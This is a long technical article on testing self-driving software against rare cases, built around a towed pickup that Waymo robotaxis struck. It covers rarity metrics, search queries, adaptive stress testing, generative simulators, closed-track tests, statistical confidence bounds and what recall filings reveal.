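| CSD | 1.06 m | 2.22 m | 0.18 m | 0.30 m |
| AMD | 1.08 m | 1.66 m | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
| SAIL | 1.02 m | 1.58 m | 0.17 m | 0.23 m |

SAIL's headline result of up to 28.8 per cent lower error on the hardest 1 per cent of cases refers to final error, which fell from 2.22 to 1.58 metres. The average error on the same cases fell by only 3.8 per cent. SAIL's final error is 8 centimetres lower than AMD's on the hardest cases but 2 centimetres higher overall.

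These "hardest" cases are the ones that an older predictor, Trajectron++, got most wrong, so a new predictor may do well on them and fail elsewhere. On each predictor's own worst 1 per cent of cases, over six seconds and with five guesses, SAIL's final error was 17.2 metres and the best rival's was 18.8. SAIL's error was 8.4 per cent lower, but 17 metres is still far too large for a planner to rely on.

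### Why a towed pickup may look common

The proxies for rarity in these studies would mostly miss the pickup. In the worked example it is 5.7 metres long, so it counts as one of Jiang's regular vehicles, as do 96 per cent of all the others. The flow rates features that a detector extracts from inside the object's box at a single moment, and does not use size directly. An ordinary pickup may have ordinary features there even with a tow truck attached, and data from a single moment does not show that it is moving tail first.

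SAIL's scores have similar gaps. Its measure of abruptness combines the fastest change in acceleration with the fastest rate of turn, and both are zero for a pickup towed steadily along a straight road. Its measure of collision risk divides the speed at which two road users approach each other by the distance between them. This is zero for the truck and the pickup, and only 0.11 per second for a car 20 metres behind and gaining 2.2 metres per second.

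The forecast error depends on the predictor. A predictor that moves vehicles along their axis would make a large error on the pickup, and that error would flag it. A lane-following predictor would predict the position of the pickup's centre almost correctly, so the case would count as easy.

SAIL found that its three scores select largely different cases. When the top 5 per cent of cases by each score are compared, any two lists share only 1.4 to 5.7 per cent of their combined cases. Using several definitions of rarity therefore finds more rare cases than using one, but a vehicle being towed steadily can score low on all three.

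### A query for towed vehicles

A hand-written query can look for the arrangement itself. Let $\theta$ be a vehicle's heading and $\varphi$ its direction of travel. The angle between the body's axis and the direction of travel is

$$\alpha = \arcsin\lvert\sin(\theta - \varphi)\rvert.$$

For the pickup, $\alpha$ is 20 degrees whether or not the detector mistakes its back for its front, so a flip can't hide the tow. The query could return every vehicle that meets these conditions for at least three seconds:

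- It moves faster than 5 metres per second.
- The median of $\alpha$ is above 10 degrees.
- Its heading changes by less than 5 degrees per second.
- Another vehicle moves at the same speed, to within 0.5 metres per second, with its centre less than 10 metres away and at a nearly constant distance.

The limits are starting points for tuning. The speed condition is needed because direction of travel is unreliable at low speed. If each position is off by about 10 centimetres, the direction measured over one second is off by about 0.8 degrees at 10 metres per second, but by 8 degrees at 1 metre per second. The third condition excludes cornering, in which the middle of any car moves at an angle to its body. The last condition identifies the towing vehicle. In the worked example, the centres of the truck and the pickup are about 5.3 metres apart. Two separate cars, each 4.5 metres long, would have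 only 80 centimetres between them if their centres were that far apart.

A pickup towed backwards in a straight line has an $\alpha$ of zero, so finding it takes a second query, for vehicles that travel tail first at more than 5 metres per second for three seconds. Unlike the first query, this one depends on the detector telling front from back.

Both queries should run on detections whose headings no tracker has corrected towards the direction of travel, since that correction erases the evidence. They will still miss tows where the detector drew one box around both vehicles. A description search can find some of these, because the camera image still shows a tow truck with something on its hook.

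False matches are acceptable if people can dismiss them quickly. Suppose the first query finds one real tow per 10,000 hours of driving and one false match per 100 hours. A reviewer who takes ten seconds per clip would need about 17 minutes to find each real tow. A vision-language model could remove many false matches first, for example by checking whether the two vehicles are attached. Waymo could also test the query on recordings that include its two collisions, since the query should return both.

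For each tow, a labeller should mark the pickup's true heading from the camera images, its link to the truck and the angle between the two vehicles. Engineers have to keep some tows out of training so that they can test on them later. They can use the towing equation to turn the others into many variants, with different wheel angles, hitch lengths and truck paths. These variants will be less reliable where tyres slip, so real recordings of tows in fast bends or on wet roads are especially useful.

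## Testing on rare cases before release

The cheapest way to test a new predictor is on recordings of tows that were kept out of its training data. Engineers give the predictor the first second of each recording and compare its forecast with what the towed vehicle did next. This covers only the tows that the fleet happened to meet. Automated search, simulation and closed tracks give engineers more control over the conditions, but engineers then have to show that the results would hold on the road.

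### Withholding combinations

An ordinary test set is a random sample of the same data as the training set, so it mostly measures performance on familiar traffic. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) splits the Waymo motion data differently. It describes each road user by an "ego" context, which covers the road user's motion, lane, and nearby signs and crossings, and a "social" context, which covers surrounding road users and how fast they are approaching. A clustering algorithm sorts each kind of context into 11 groups, giving 121 possible combinations for each type of road user.

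The researchers then withheld groups in which a simple Kalman-filter forecast made large errors. In their closed-world setting, the training data contains both contexts, but never together. In the open-world setting, at least one context is missing from the training data. The table shows the results for Motion Transformer, a well-established predictor.

| Setting | Measure | Familiar combinations | Withheld combinations | Increase |
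|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | minADE | 2.11 m | 2.11 m | 0.2% |
| Closed-world | minFDE | 4.63 m | 4.99 m | 7.8% |
| Open-world | minADE | 1.97 m | 2.12 m | 7.8% |
| Open-world | minFDE | 4.33 m | 5.15 m | 19.0% |

The overall increases of 5.0 and 14.7 per cent also include a third measure, which penalises the predictor for giving its best path a low probability. A team that looked only at minADE would have concluded that new combinations of familiar contexts did not make predictions worse.

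Stoler and colleagues added network modules that the predictor mixes according to the context, and trained it to estimate how difficult each case is. This reduced the increases to 2.8 and 11.5 per cent, measured against the original predictor's results on familiar combinations. Measured against its own results on familiar combinations, the improved predictor is about 7.2 per cent worse on withheld combinations in the closed-world setting and 12.8 per cent worse in the open-world one. The gap grew in the closed-world setting because the method helped familiar cases more than new ones.

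### What an average hides

Most cases are easy even in test sets chosen to be difficult, so Stoler and colleagues calculate the error for each class of difficulty and then average the classes. Tows are so rare that they barely affect an ordinary average. Suppose one vehicle in 10,000 is a pickup towed at an angle, and the predictor's final error is 10.4 metres for the pickup and 2 metres for everything else. The tows raise the average error by 0.8 millimetres. A new release that predicted the other vehicles 1 per cent better would lower the average by 2 centimetres, so it would look like an improvement even if it had introduced the large error on tows.

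A test report therefore needs separate results for angled and aligned tows, and for vehicles towed tail first and nose first, with the number of recordings beside each. With only eleven groups of contexts, tows probably won't have their own group, so engineers have to define the split by hand. For a closed-world test, they could train on pickups towed tail first in line with the truck and on vehicles towed nose first at an angle, and withhold pickups towed tail first at an angle. For an open-world test, they would withhold all tows from training.

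A towing vehicle and the vehicle it tows should also stay together, in either the training data or the test data. *LongComp* assigns individual road users, rather than whole scenes, to training or testing. This could put a tow truck in the training data and the pickup it is towing in the test data, and a network that had memorised the truck's path could then predict the pickup's path fairly well.

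### Searching for failures

Recordings contain only the sensor errors that happened to occur. Adaptive stress testing searches for other errors that would make the software fail, and favours likely ones. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied it to a PointPillars lidar detector, a Kalman-filter tracker and CoverNet, a predictor that chooses from a fixed set of paths. At each step, a search algorithm alters the lidar data and receives a reward:

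$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the software has failed,} \\ \log p(a) & \text{if the scene is still running,} \\ -\alpha & \text{if the scene ends without a failure.} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability of the disturbance $a$, and $\alpha$ is a large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total reward is the most likely one that causes a failure.

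The first experiment used a vehicle that was turning left while passing partly out of view. Each of its lidar points had a 10 per cent chance of disappearing, so each extra point removed made the disturbance nine times less likely. The search found that removing 15 points from the front of the vehicle at a single moment made the detector get the heading wrong by almost 180 degrees. The predictor then forecast that the vehicle would travel in the opposite direction. An older method, which removes the points a detector relies on most, removed 112 points. This made the detector lose the vehicle, so there was no forecast to examine.

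For a larger test, the team added simulated rain to 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes. They counted a tracking failure when the tracker lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres. They counted a prediction failure when the five predicted paths with the highest confidence all ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position.

| Rain and type of failure | Scenes with a failure, random search | Scenes with a failure, adaptive stress testing |
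|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, tracking or prediction | 25.1% | 51.2% |
| Lighter rain, tracking or prediction | 22.1% | 31.7% |
| Lighter rain, prediction only | 21.9% | 29.3% |

The adaptive search took about 90 minutes per scene, compared with 60 for the random search. Every failure in the first two rows was a tracking failure, because the tracker usually failed before a wrong forecast could develop. The team found prediction failures only when they set the search to ignore tracking.

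The failure criteria would need to be stricter for a towed pickup. In the worked example, a forecast along the body's axis is off by 15 metres only after 4.3 seconds. On a straight road, a lane-following forecast is never off by that much, even though it misses the corner of the pickup that sticks out into the next lane.

The assumed probabilities also guide the search. In the first experiment, lidar points disappear independently, but a passing van hides all the points on a vehicle's front at once. Heading errors aren't independent either. Suppose a detector reports a pickup's heading backwards in one frame out of 20. If the errors were independent, ten in a row would have a probability of about $10^{-13}$, and the search would avoid them. But successive frames show nearly the same view, so a detector that has made the mistake once will probably make it again.

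### A search on commercial software

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. They simulated another vehicle moving into the truck's lane and added errors to that vehicle's estimated position. Random errors caused no collision in 2,000 runs. When the errors came from a search method called adaptive stress testing, 94.6 per cent of 300 runs ended in a collision.

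That percentage measures how well the search learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck would crash. The search had also settled on variations of one pattern of errors, a common weakness called mode collapse. The team therefore tried a second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, which generates many error sequences, keeps the 30 per cent that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generator on those and repeats. This produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the errors that caused them were more varied and more likely to occur. Four of the nine were unavoidable by the time the danger was clear, because avoiding them would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. The other five pointed to faults in the planner.

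Warner and colleagues disturb only the other vehicle's position and leave heading and velocity errors to future work. Engineers could adapt the search to tows by varying the pickup's estimated heading and the angle of its trailing wheels. The search would count a failure whenever the forecast showed the next lane clear while the pickup's corner was in it.

### Replayed and edited recordings

Engineers can stage a tow in simulation, but a simulator that is milder than reality gives false confidence, and one with unrealistic faults raises false alarms. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of this problem. Only 61 reported measurements in more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. The reviewers warn that using real recordings in a simulator does not by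 itself establish that simulated and physical tests give the same result.

The simplest simulation replays recorded sensor data through new software. Waymo could replay its two Phoenix recordings and check whether the new forecast keeps the pickup in the lane. Replay becomes inaccurate once the new software would have driven differently. If the car now brakes at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds, it should be 6 metres behind its recorded position, but the recording still shows the view from the recorded position. Replay is therefore suitable for checking headings and forecasts. Engineers need closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions change its later sensor data, to test whether the car avoids the pickup.

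Engineers can run a closed-loop test by reconstructing a three-dimensional scene from a recording and letting the car drive through it. They can also edit the scene by moving or turning other vehicles. However, a car that followed the towed pickup recorded only its grille and perhaps one side, so turning the pickup round exposes surfaces that no sensor recorded. The background has similar gaps. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026) found that images from NVIDIA's reconstruction software, NuRec, became much less realistic as the simulated car moved away from the recorded path.

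### Generated scenes

Generative simulators avoid these gaps by producing new sensor data from what a network has learned about how the world looks. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates camera and lidar data. Engineers control it with driving commands, a layout of the road and its users, or a written description. The published examples include an elephant, a tornado and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

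The truck in the example faces an unusual direction but is apparently standing still, so a predictor that expected it to stay put would be right. The Phoenix pickup was harder to forecast because it was moving at an angle to its body. The announcement does not mention towed vehicles, the number of test scenes or the share of them that Waymo's software passed. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also points out the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations. The truck clip shows that Waymo can generate such a scene, but a pass rate would require many such scenes and a stated criterion for passing.

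In June 2026, NVIDIA published more detail about its own generative simulator, OmniDreams. The model starts from one camera image and a written description. For each later moment, it also receives a simple drawing of the scene, with lines for the lanes and a box for each road user. The box's shading shows which way the road user faces. The model generates the next camera frames, a driving program responds to them, and the simulator updates the drawing. OmniDreams produces no lidar data, so it can't test a lidar detector.

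### Whether a generated tow obeys the hitch

In OmniDreams, the boxes of other road users follow paths that the scenario's author sets in advance, so the author has to calculate a towed pickup's path from the towing equation. If the author instead moves the pickup along its body's axis, it will slide out of the lane, and a predictor with the same error will pass the test. A short program can check the boxes beforehand by measuring whether the two vehicles stay joined at the hitch and whether the trailing wheels roll without sliding sideways.

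The images need a separate check because nearly every moving vehicle in the training recordings travels front first. Given a box that travels tail first, the model might still draw tail lights where the pickup's grille should be. The test would then show an ordinary pickup driving forwards at an odd angle. People can check a sample of frames by eye, or engineers can run a detector that estimates heading from a single image.

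Skipping the boxes makes the geometry less certain. When Basant and colleagues inserted an unusual object into only the first image, the result often contained visual faults because the drawing had no box for the object. They trained another version of the model with some boxes of moving road users removed at random, and it learned to continue an object's motion from the images alone. This works for an animal crossing the road, but nothing in this version forces a towed pickup to stay attached to the truck or keep its angle.

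In a closed-loop test, a collision may result from the simulator's delay rather than a fault in the car's software. OmniDreams generates frames in blocks, and in NVIDIA's tests the driving program could revise its plan only every 533 milliseconds. In the earlier invented bus example, a delay of a fifth of a second turned a safe stop into a collision at 10 mph.

### Evidence of realism

Basant and colleagues ran a standard camera detector on 1,000 generated clips. Its average precision was 0.400, or 0.388 when weighted by heading accuracy. Reversed headings for about three detected vehicles in 100 would produce that difference, so the generated vehicles seem to mostly face the way their boxes do, at least in ordinary traffic. The researchers give no score for the same detector on the real clips, so it is hard to judge how much of its error came from the generated images.

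The researchers also compared four driving programs in 501 scenes, first in NuRec and then in OmniDreams. Both simulators ranked the programs in the same order by their rate of collisions and departures from the road. NVIDIA considers agreement with real-world rankings the ultimate test of a simulator, but this test used NuRec's rankings as the reference. The researchers justify this by saying that NuRec is close to reality near the recorded path, and they counted only incidents within 4 metres of that path. Three of the four programs were the same software with four, two or one cameras, so their order was fairly predictable. Agreement on average results also doesn't show whether the simulator is accurate for a particular rare case.

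Image quality declines during a run. The statistical difference between the final model's video and real video scored 95.5 in the first five seconds and 268.4 between 15 and 20 seconds. In a tow test, the pickup must keep its shape and angle throughout, so short runs that begin with the pickup already in view are more reliable.

### Staged tests on closed tracks

Closed-track tests involve real sensors, tyres and light. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, describe tests at Mcity, a University of Michigan test site. A dummy car or child rides on a low robot platform that a real car can drive over without damage. The platform times its movements to the approaching car, which gets information about the test only through its own sensors. A Tesla with supervised self-driving software passed all ten cases,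 five with a dummy car turning left across its path and five with a dummy child crossing the road.

For vehicles that cut in, the Mcity team systematically varied the distance and the difference in speed. They graded each combination by comparing how hard a driver would have to brake with how hard human drivers braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They ran each case three times and failed the software if any run ended in a collision.

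In simulation, the open-source software Autoware passed six of the 14 kinds of situation it was tested on. Two of the six resemble parts of the Phoenix encounter. Autoware had no collisions in 36 cases in which a vehicle moving the same way strayed into its lane, or in 84 cases in which a stopped vehicle partly blocked its lane. But in 51 per cent of the first group it drove aggressively before the other vehicle strayed, and in 67 per cent of the second it kept needlessly far from the stopped vehicle.

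These simulations gave Autoware the true state of every object instead of sensor data, as did a later track test with virtual traffic. The researchers acknowledge this simplification. It would be a serious one for a towed pickup, because the tests could not show whether a detector would reverse the pickup's heading.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested a small model car in four set-ups: pure simulation, a real indoor track with simulated sensor data, a real indoor track with virtual obstacles blended into real sensor data, and a real indoor track with real obstacles. The car often failed in different ways in different set-ups, and differences in sensor data mattered more than differences in how the car responded to commands. Blending virtual obstacles into real sensor data came closest to real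 driving. Results from an indoor model car are weak evidence about robotaxis, but they are a reason to keep real sensor data in tests of strange-looking objects.

A team could stage a tow at Mcity by mounting a dummy pickup on a platform, turned 20 degrees from the platform's heading, and driving the platform straight ahead. The dummy would stay at an angle to its direction of travel, as the Phoenix pickup did, and a collision would do little harm.

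A problem can persist even after cars pass a staged test. In early December 2025, after Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, a school transport official provided seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The NTSB lists incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026. In the first, a remote agent in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt, and the car then drove past a bus whose stop arms were out. A parking-lot test could easily leave out the remote agent's role in the decision.

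### A grid of 864 tows

A systematic test for towed vehicles can vary six factors, most of which appear in Waymo's description of the collisions or in the worked example. The test car approaches the tow truck from behind in the next lane.

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Steer angle of the trailing wheels | 0°; 5°, 10°, 20° and 30° with the trailing end towards the car's lane; 10°, 20° and 30° with it away from that lane | 8 |
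| Facing | Tail first, nose first | 2 |
| Speed of the tow truck | 3, 10 and 15 m/s | 3 |
| Position of the truck in its lane | Centred, 0.4 m nearer the car's lane, 0.4 m further from it | 3 |
| Visibility | Dry daylight, night, heavy rain | 3 |
| Tow truck | In the car's view, hidden from it | 2 |

The number of cases is

$$8 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 864.$$

The aligned tow at 0 degrees is a control, since software with the Phoenix fault might handle it well. The tows that lean away from the car's lane test whether the car brakes unnecessarily. A pickup towed nose first rolls on its rear wheels, which normally cannot steer, so the angled nose-first cases represent something like a bent axle. They are worth including because they separate the effect of the angle from the effect of travelling tail first.

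According to the towing equation, the body settles at the same angle as the wheels, but on the opposite side. The next table shows how far the pickup's corner enters the car's lane, using the dimensions from the worked example. Negative numbers mean the pickup stays in the truck's lane.

| Steer angle, trailing end towards the car's lane | Truck 0.4 m further away | Truck centred | Truck 0.4 m nearer |
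|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.20 m | −0.80 m | −0.40 m |
| 5° | −0.79 m | −0.39 m | 0.01 m |
| 10° | −0.40 m | 0.00 m | 0.40 m |
| 20° | 0.35 m | 0.75 m | 1.15 m |
| 30° | 1.02 m | 1.42 m | 1.82 m |

A car 2 metres wide in the middle of its lane has 0.8 metres free on each side. If it ignored the pickup and drove straight on, it would hit the pickup in only four of the 24 combinations of steer angle and truck position, or 144 of the 864 cases. If the test checked only for contact, the car would pass the other 83 per cent. If the test required a gap of half a metre, the car would fail 252 cases.

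### Separate criteria for heading, forecast and clearance

The criteria below cover each stage of the software separately, because a single result for each case wouldn't show engineers what caused a failure. The limits are starting points that a team would adjust for its own sensors and planner.

| What the test measures | Criterion for passing |
|---|---|
| Heading, once the car has had the pickup in view for half a second | The body's axis is within 5° of the truth in 95% of frames, and no 180-degree flip lasts longer than 0.3 s |
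| Forecast | On the most probable path, every corner of the box is within 0.5 m of the truth after 1 s and within 1 m after 3 s. Paths that are right about whether the pickup blocks the next lane have a total probability of at least 90% |
| Clearance | The car never comes within 0.5 m of the pickup. If the pickup stays out of its lane, the car doesn't brake harder than 3 m/s² |

The forecast criterion measures error at the box's corners so that it fails predictors that assume the vehicle follows its lane. In the worked example, such a forecast is off by 0.6 metres at the centre after three seconds but by 1.6 metres at the corner in the next lane, so it fails. A constant-velocity forecast that keeps the box's angle passes. In the two combinations where the corner is within a centimetre of the lane's edge, engineers should leave out the question of whether the lane is blocked, because a tiny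 measurement error would change the correct answer.

A car can keep enough clearance to pass a test even when it has misjudged another vehicle's heading or future motion, for instance because its planner stays behind all large vehicles. The fault would then reappear when someone changed the planner. A planner can also drive too close despite receiving a correct forecast.

The pattern of failures helps to locate a fault. If forecasts fail only when the tow truck is in view, the software probably recognises the tow and expects the pickup to swing back into line. If they fail whether or not the truck is in view, the software is more likely treating the pickup as an independent vehicle. Either error would fit Waymo's description of the Phoenix collisions. If forecasts fail only for vehicles travelling tail first, that suggests a fault in the heading estimate.

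The results also need a breakdown by factor. Software that failed every tail-first case with a 20-degree angle towards the car's lane would fail 54 cases and still pass 94 per cent overall. The overall rate doesn't measure the probability of success on the road, because the grid contains twice as many tows at 30 degrees as aligned ones. The grid also leaves out bends and braking trucks, which need separate tests.

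With three runs per case, as at Mcity, the grid takes 2,592 runs. That is about 14 hours of simulated driving at 20 seconds per run, or 432 hours on a track at ten minutes per run, including preparation. A more practical plan is to run the whole grid in simulation and repeat part of it on the track. For example, engineers could repeat the 24 combinations of steer angle and truck position with the pickup tail first, at 10 metres per second, in daylight and with the truck in view. Three runs of each would take 12 hours. If the car passes a case in simulation but fails it on the track, the simulation gave false confidence, and engineers should look for the cause before they trust the simulated results for the other 840 cases.

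Developers who know the test grid may tune their software to it, even without meaning to. An independent tester can guard against this by adding angles the developers have not seen, such as 15 and 25 degrees.

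## Deciding whether a gap is closed

Staged tests show whether new software can handle the tows engineers thought of. Before a company can say it has fixed the problem, it also needs to know how often its cars will fail on the tows they meet in traffic.

### How many encounters are enough

Suppose a car fails on a fraction $p$ of the angled tows it meets, and one outcome has no bearing on the next. The chance of $n$ encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives such a record a 5 per cent chance follows from

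$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

According to the statistical rule of three, $n$ encounters without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes 300 encounters. Waymo hasn't published how often its cars meet such tows, but if it happens once in 10 million miles, 300 encounters would take 3 billion miles. In late 2025 the fleet was adding 2 million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that pace, driving 3 billion miles would take 29 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 470 encounters. Each new software release also restarts the count, unless engineers can show that it handles tows the same way as the last one.

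At the same assumed rate, Waymo's cars would have met about 20 angled tows in the roughly 200 million miles since the 2023 fix. Even if they handled all 20 correctly, that would only show that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent.

Staged tests supply encounters much faster, but the mixture of tows is the tester's choice. The failure rate on the road is

$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the failure rate for one configuration of tow and $w_i$ is that configuration's share of real tows. Tests can measure $p_i$, but only driving records can supply $w_i$. If 10 per cent of real tows are of kinds that the tests left out, a perfect test result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 10 per cent.

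A bound of 1 per cent may be stricter than necessary for this fault alone. If a car encounters one tow every 10 million miles and fails on a tenth of them, it has one such collision every 100 million miles. But if there are a thousand equally rare situations and the car fails on a tenth of each, it has a collision every 100,000 miles. A company can therefore accept a weak bound on one rare fault only if it has some idea of how many others remain.

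### When every car makes the same mistake

The rule of three assumes that encounters are independent. Human drivers who come up behind the same towed vehicle differ in skill and attention, so one driver's mistake doesn't make the next driver's much more likely. But robotaxis running the same software release have the same weaknesses. In Phoenix, the second Waymo car hit the same pickup minutes after the first.

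If encounters come in groups of $m$, and outcomes within a group have a correlation $\rho$, then $n$ encounters carry only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If 300 successful encounters were really 150 tows that each met two cars, and both cars always did the same thing, the bound would be 2 per cent instead of 1.

Freeway construction zones produced larger groups. Waymo's NHTSA filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes five incidents in Phoenix on 19 April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. With a correlation of 0.8, seven cars at one site count as 1.2 independent encounters.

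Fast warnings are also valuable because the cars share software. An impact could trigger an automatic message instructing every nearby car to stay behind any towed vehicle until a person has reviewed the recording, even if no one understands the fault yet. A tow truck at 30 mph covers half a mile a minute, so the radius of the warning area has to grow by half a mile every minute. Waymo has not said whether the first car in Phoenix sent any warning. There was no impact in the construction zones, so an alert there would depend on a remote assistant or on a check that detects when the car is somewhere it shouldn't be.

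### Narrow patches and unintended effects

A fix can be too narrow. If engineers add a rule that a pickup behind a tow truck keeps its angle, the rule does nothing when the pickup hides the truck. Waymo's 2024 recall over utility poles shows how a precise definition can invite this. One of its cars had hit a wooden pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a collision required four conditions at once:

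- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

Removing any one condition would have prevented the defect as defined. Waymo changed both the map and the software's response to poles, so the improved software would still apply to a pole missing from the map. That is better evidence of a general fix than a map correction alone. The changes did not cover every fixed obstacle, though. Waymo was already working separately on collisions with gates and chains, and the recall for those came a year later.

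A fix can also have effects beyond its target. Engineers look for these with regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new software. The tests need to cover a change's effects on existing features, as the school-bus recall of December 2025 shows. Waymo's cars had long used a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that after this change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus. It then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

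The new predictions may well have been better on average, but the filing doesn't include that comparison. The release could have passed a test that measured only prediction error, because the harm came from how another feature used the predictions. A regression test for a tow fix therefore has to run the complete software and check the car's behaviour around ordinary trailers, breakdown trucks and reversing cars as well as angled tows.

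Comparing two releases recording by recording is more sensitive than comparing their averages. If they behave differently on only 16 of 100,000 recordings, and the new release is worse on 12 of those, the overall failure rate has risen by less than one in 10,000. But if neither release were better, chance would produce a result at least that unfavourable to the new one only about 4 per cent of the time. Engineers should look at those 12 recordings first.

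### Days to fix, longer to validate

Delaying a fix leaves cars exposed to the known fault, but a hurried fix may fail or introduce a new one. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, handled this by limiting where its cars drove. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. When a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, Zoox's defective software could make what the company calls an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane, and plan a path around that forecast.

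The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), gives an unusually full timeline. Zoox stopped all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later, it resumed driving in areas with lower speed limits because it had found through simulation and analysis that the problem arose only above 40 mph. It identified the cause on 11 April, tested an update in simulation and on cars with human drivers, approved it on 15 April and had it in every car by 17 April. The restriction allowed Zoox to test the fix before releasing it, without continued exposure to the problem.

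Waymo responded similarly to flooding. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected deep water on a 40 mph road and drove into it at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo excluded places and times with a high risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Towed vehicles can appear on any road at any time, so a company can't avoid them by keeping its cars out of certain areas. It could instead set a temporary rule, such as staying behind every towed vehicle. Waymo's filing on the Phoenix collisions mentions no such rule for the nine days before its update began.

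Releasing an update to part of the fleet first can expose common problems, but it is a weak check on rare ones. If a fleet drives 2 million miles a week, a tenth of it covers 400,000 miles in two weeks. If cars encounter one tow every 10 million miles on average, that tenth has about a 4 per cent chance of encountering one in that time.

### What safety standards ask about unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design or performance is inadequate for the situation. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Under the standard, developers should make the known hazardous situations safe, then look for unknown ones through varied road driving, simulation and analysis until the remaining risk meets a target they have justified.

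The angled tow was presumably an unknown hazard for Waymo until the collisions in December 2023 made it a known one, which the company could reproduce and test. The collisions also showed that Waymo's earlier search for hazards had missed it, and fixing how the software handles angled tows does not correct that search.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers who follow it define indicators that would show when a claim in the argument is false, and keep monitoring them after release. For the tow, one claim might be that forecasts are accurate for towed vehicles, and the indicator might be the number of lasting forecast errors per million miles. UL 4600 also calls for an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a number of test miles. Neither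 standard is legally binding on US robotaxi companies.

Companies have published outlines of their safety cases. Waymo's 2023 outline describes how the company aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk" and renew that judgement with evidence from the road. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, includes in its framework a claim that it finds and corrects problems throughout a vehicle's life. These documents explain how the companies structure their arguments, but contain little of the evidence an outsider would need to check a particular fix.

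One way to estimate unknown hazards is to count surprises that have occurred only once. Suppose engineers record 200 unexpected events in 50 million miles and sort them into kinds, of which 40 have a single example. A method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the rate of entirely new kinds as

$$\frac{40}{50\text{ million miles}},$$

or one every 1.25 million miles. If this rate falls from release to release, the search is catching up. The estimate depends on consistent sorting, since lumping a towed pickup together with a parked one would hide a new kind.

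### What recall filings reveal about a fix

NHTSA enforces the rule that a recall report must describe the remedy. After the flood recall, it told Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy, which Waymo had not yet supplied. In its letter on the pole recall, NHTSA also asked for eight quarterly status reports. These reports track how many vehicles have received a remedy, so they are of little use when a company has already updated its whole fleet.

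The recall report form has no field for the number of test scenes, the failure rate before and after the fix, or the results of regression tests. Waymo writes that the school-bus update followed "successful validation" but gives no figures. It worded its filing on collisions with gates and chains, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), more carefully than most, claiming only that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The filing mentions 16 collisions but gives no rates.

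NHTSA can use a recall query to examine a remedy afterwards. It opened one into Waymo's school-bus fix on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo had updated every car.

### The record of later recalls

The dates below come from the filings and from press reports of the latest recalls.

| Fault | Earliest event described | Software fix in all cars | Later record |
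|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | No repeat in the later recalls |
| Waymo: poles | 21 May 2024 | 3 June 2024 | No repeat in the later recalls |
| Waymo: gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | No repeat in the later recalls |
| Zoox: car creeping from a driveway | 8 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 | No repeat in the later recalls |
| Waymo: school buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | Most known incidents came after the fix |
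| Waymo: flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | In development when filed | Service paused in two states in May |
| Waymo: freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November |
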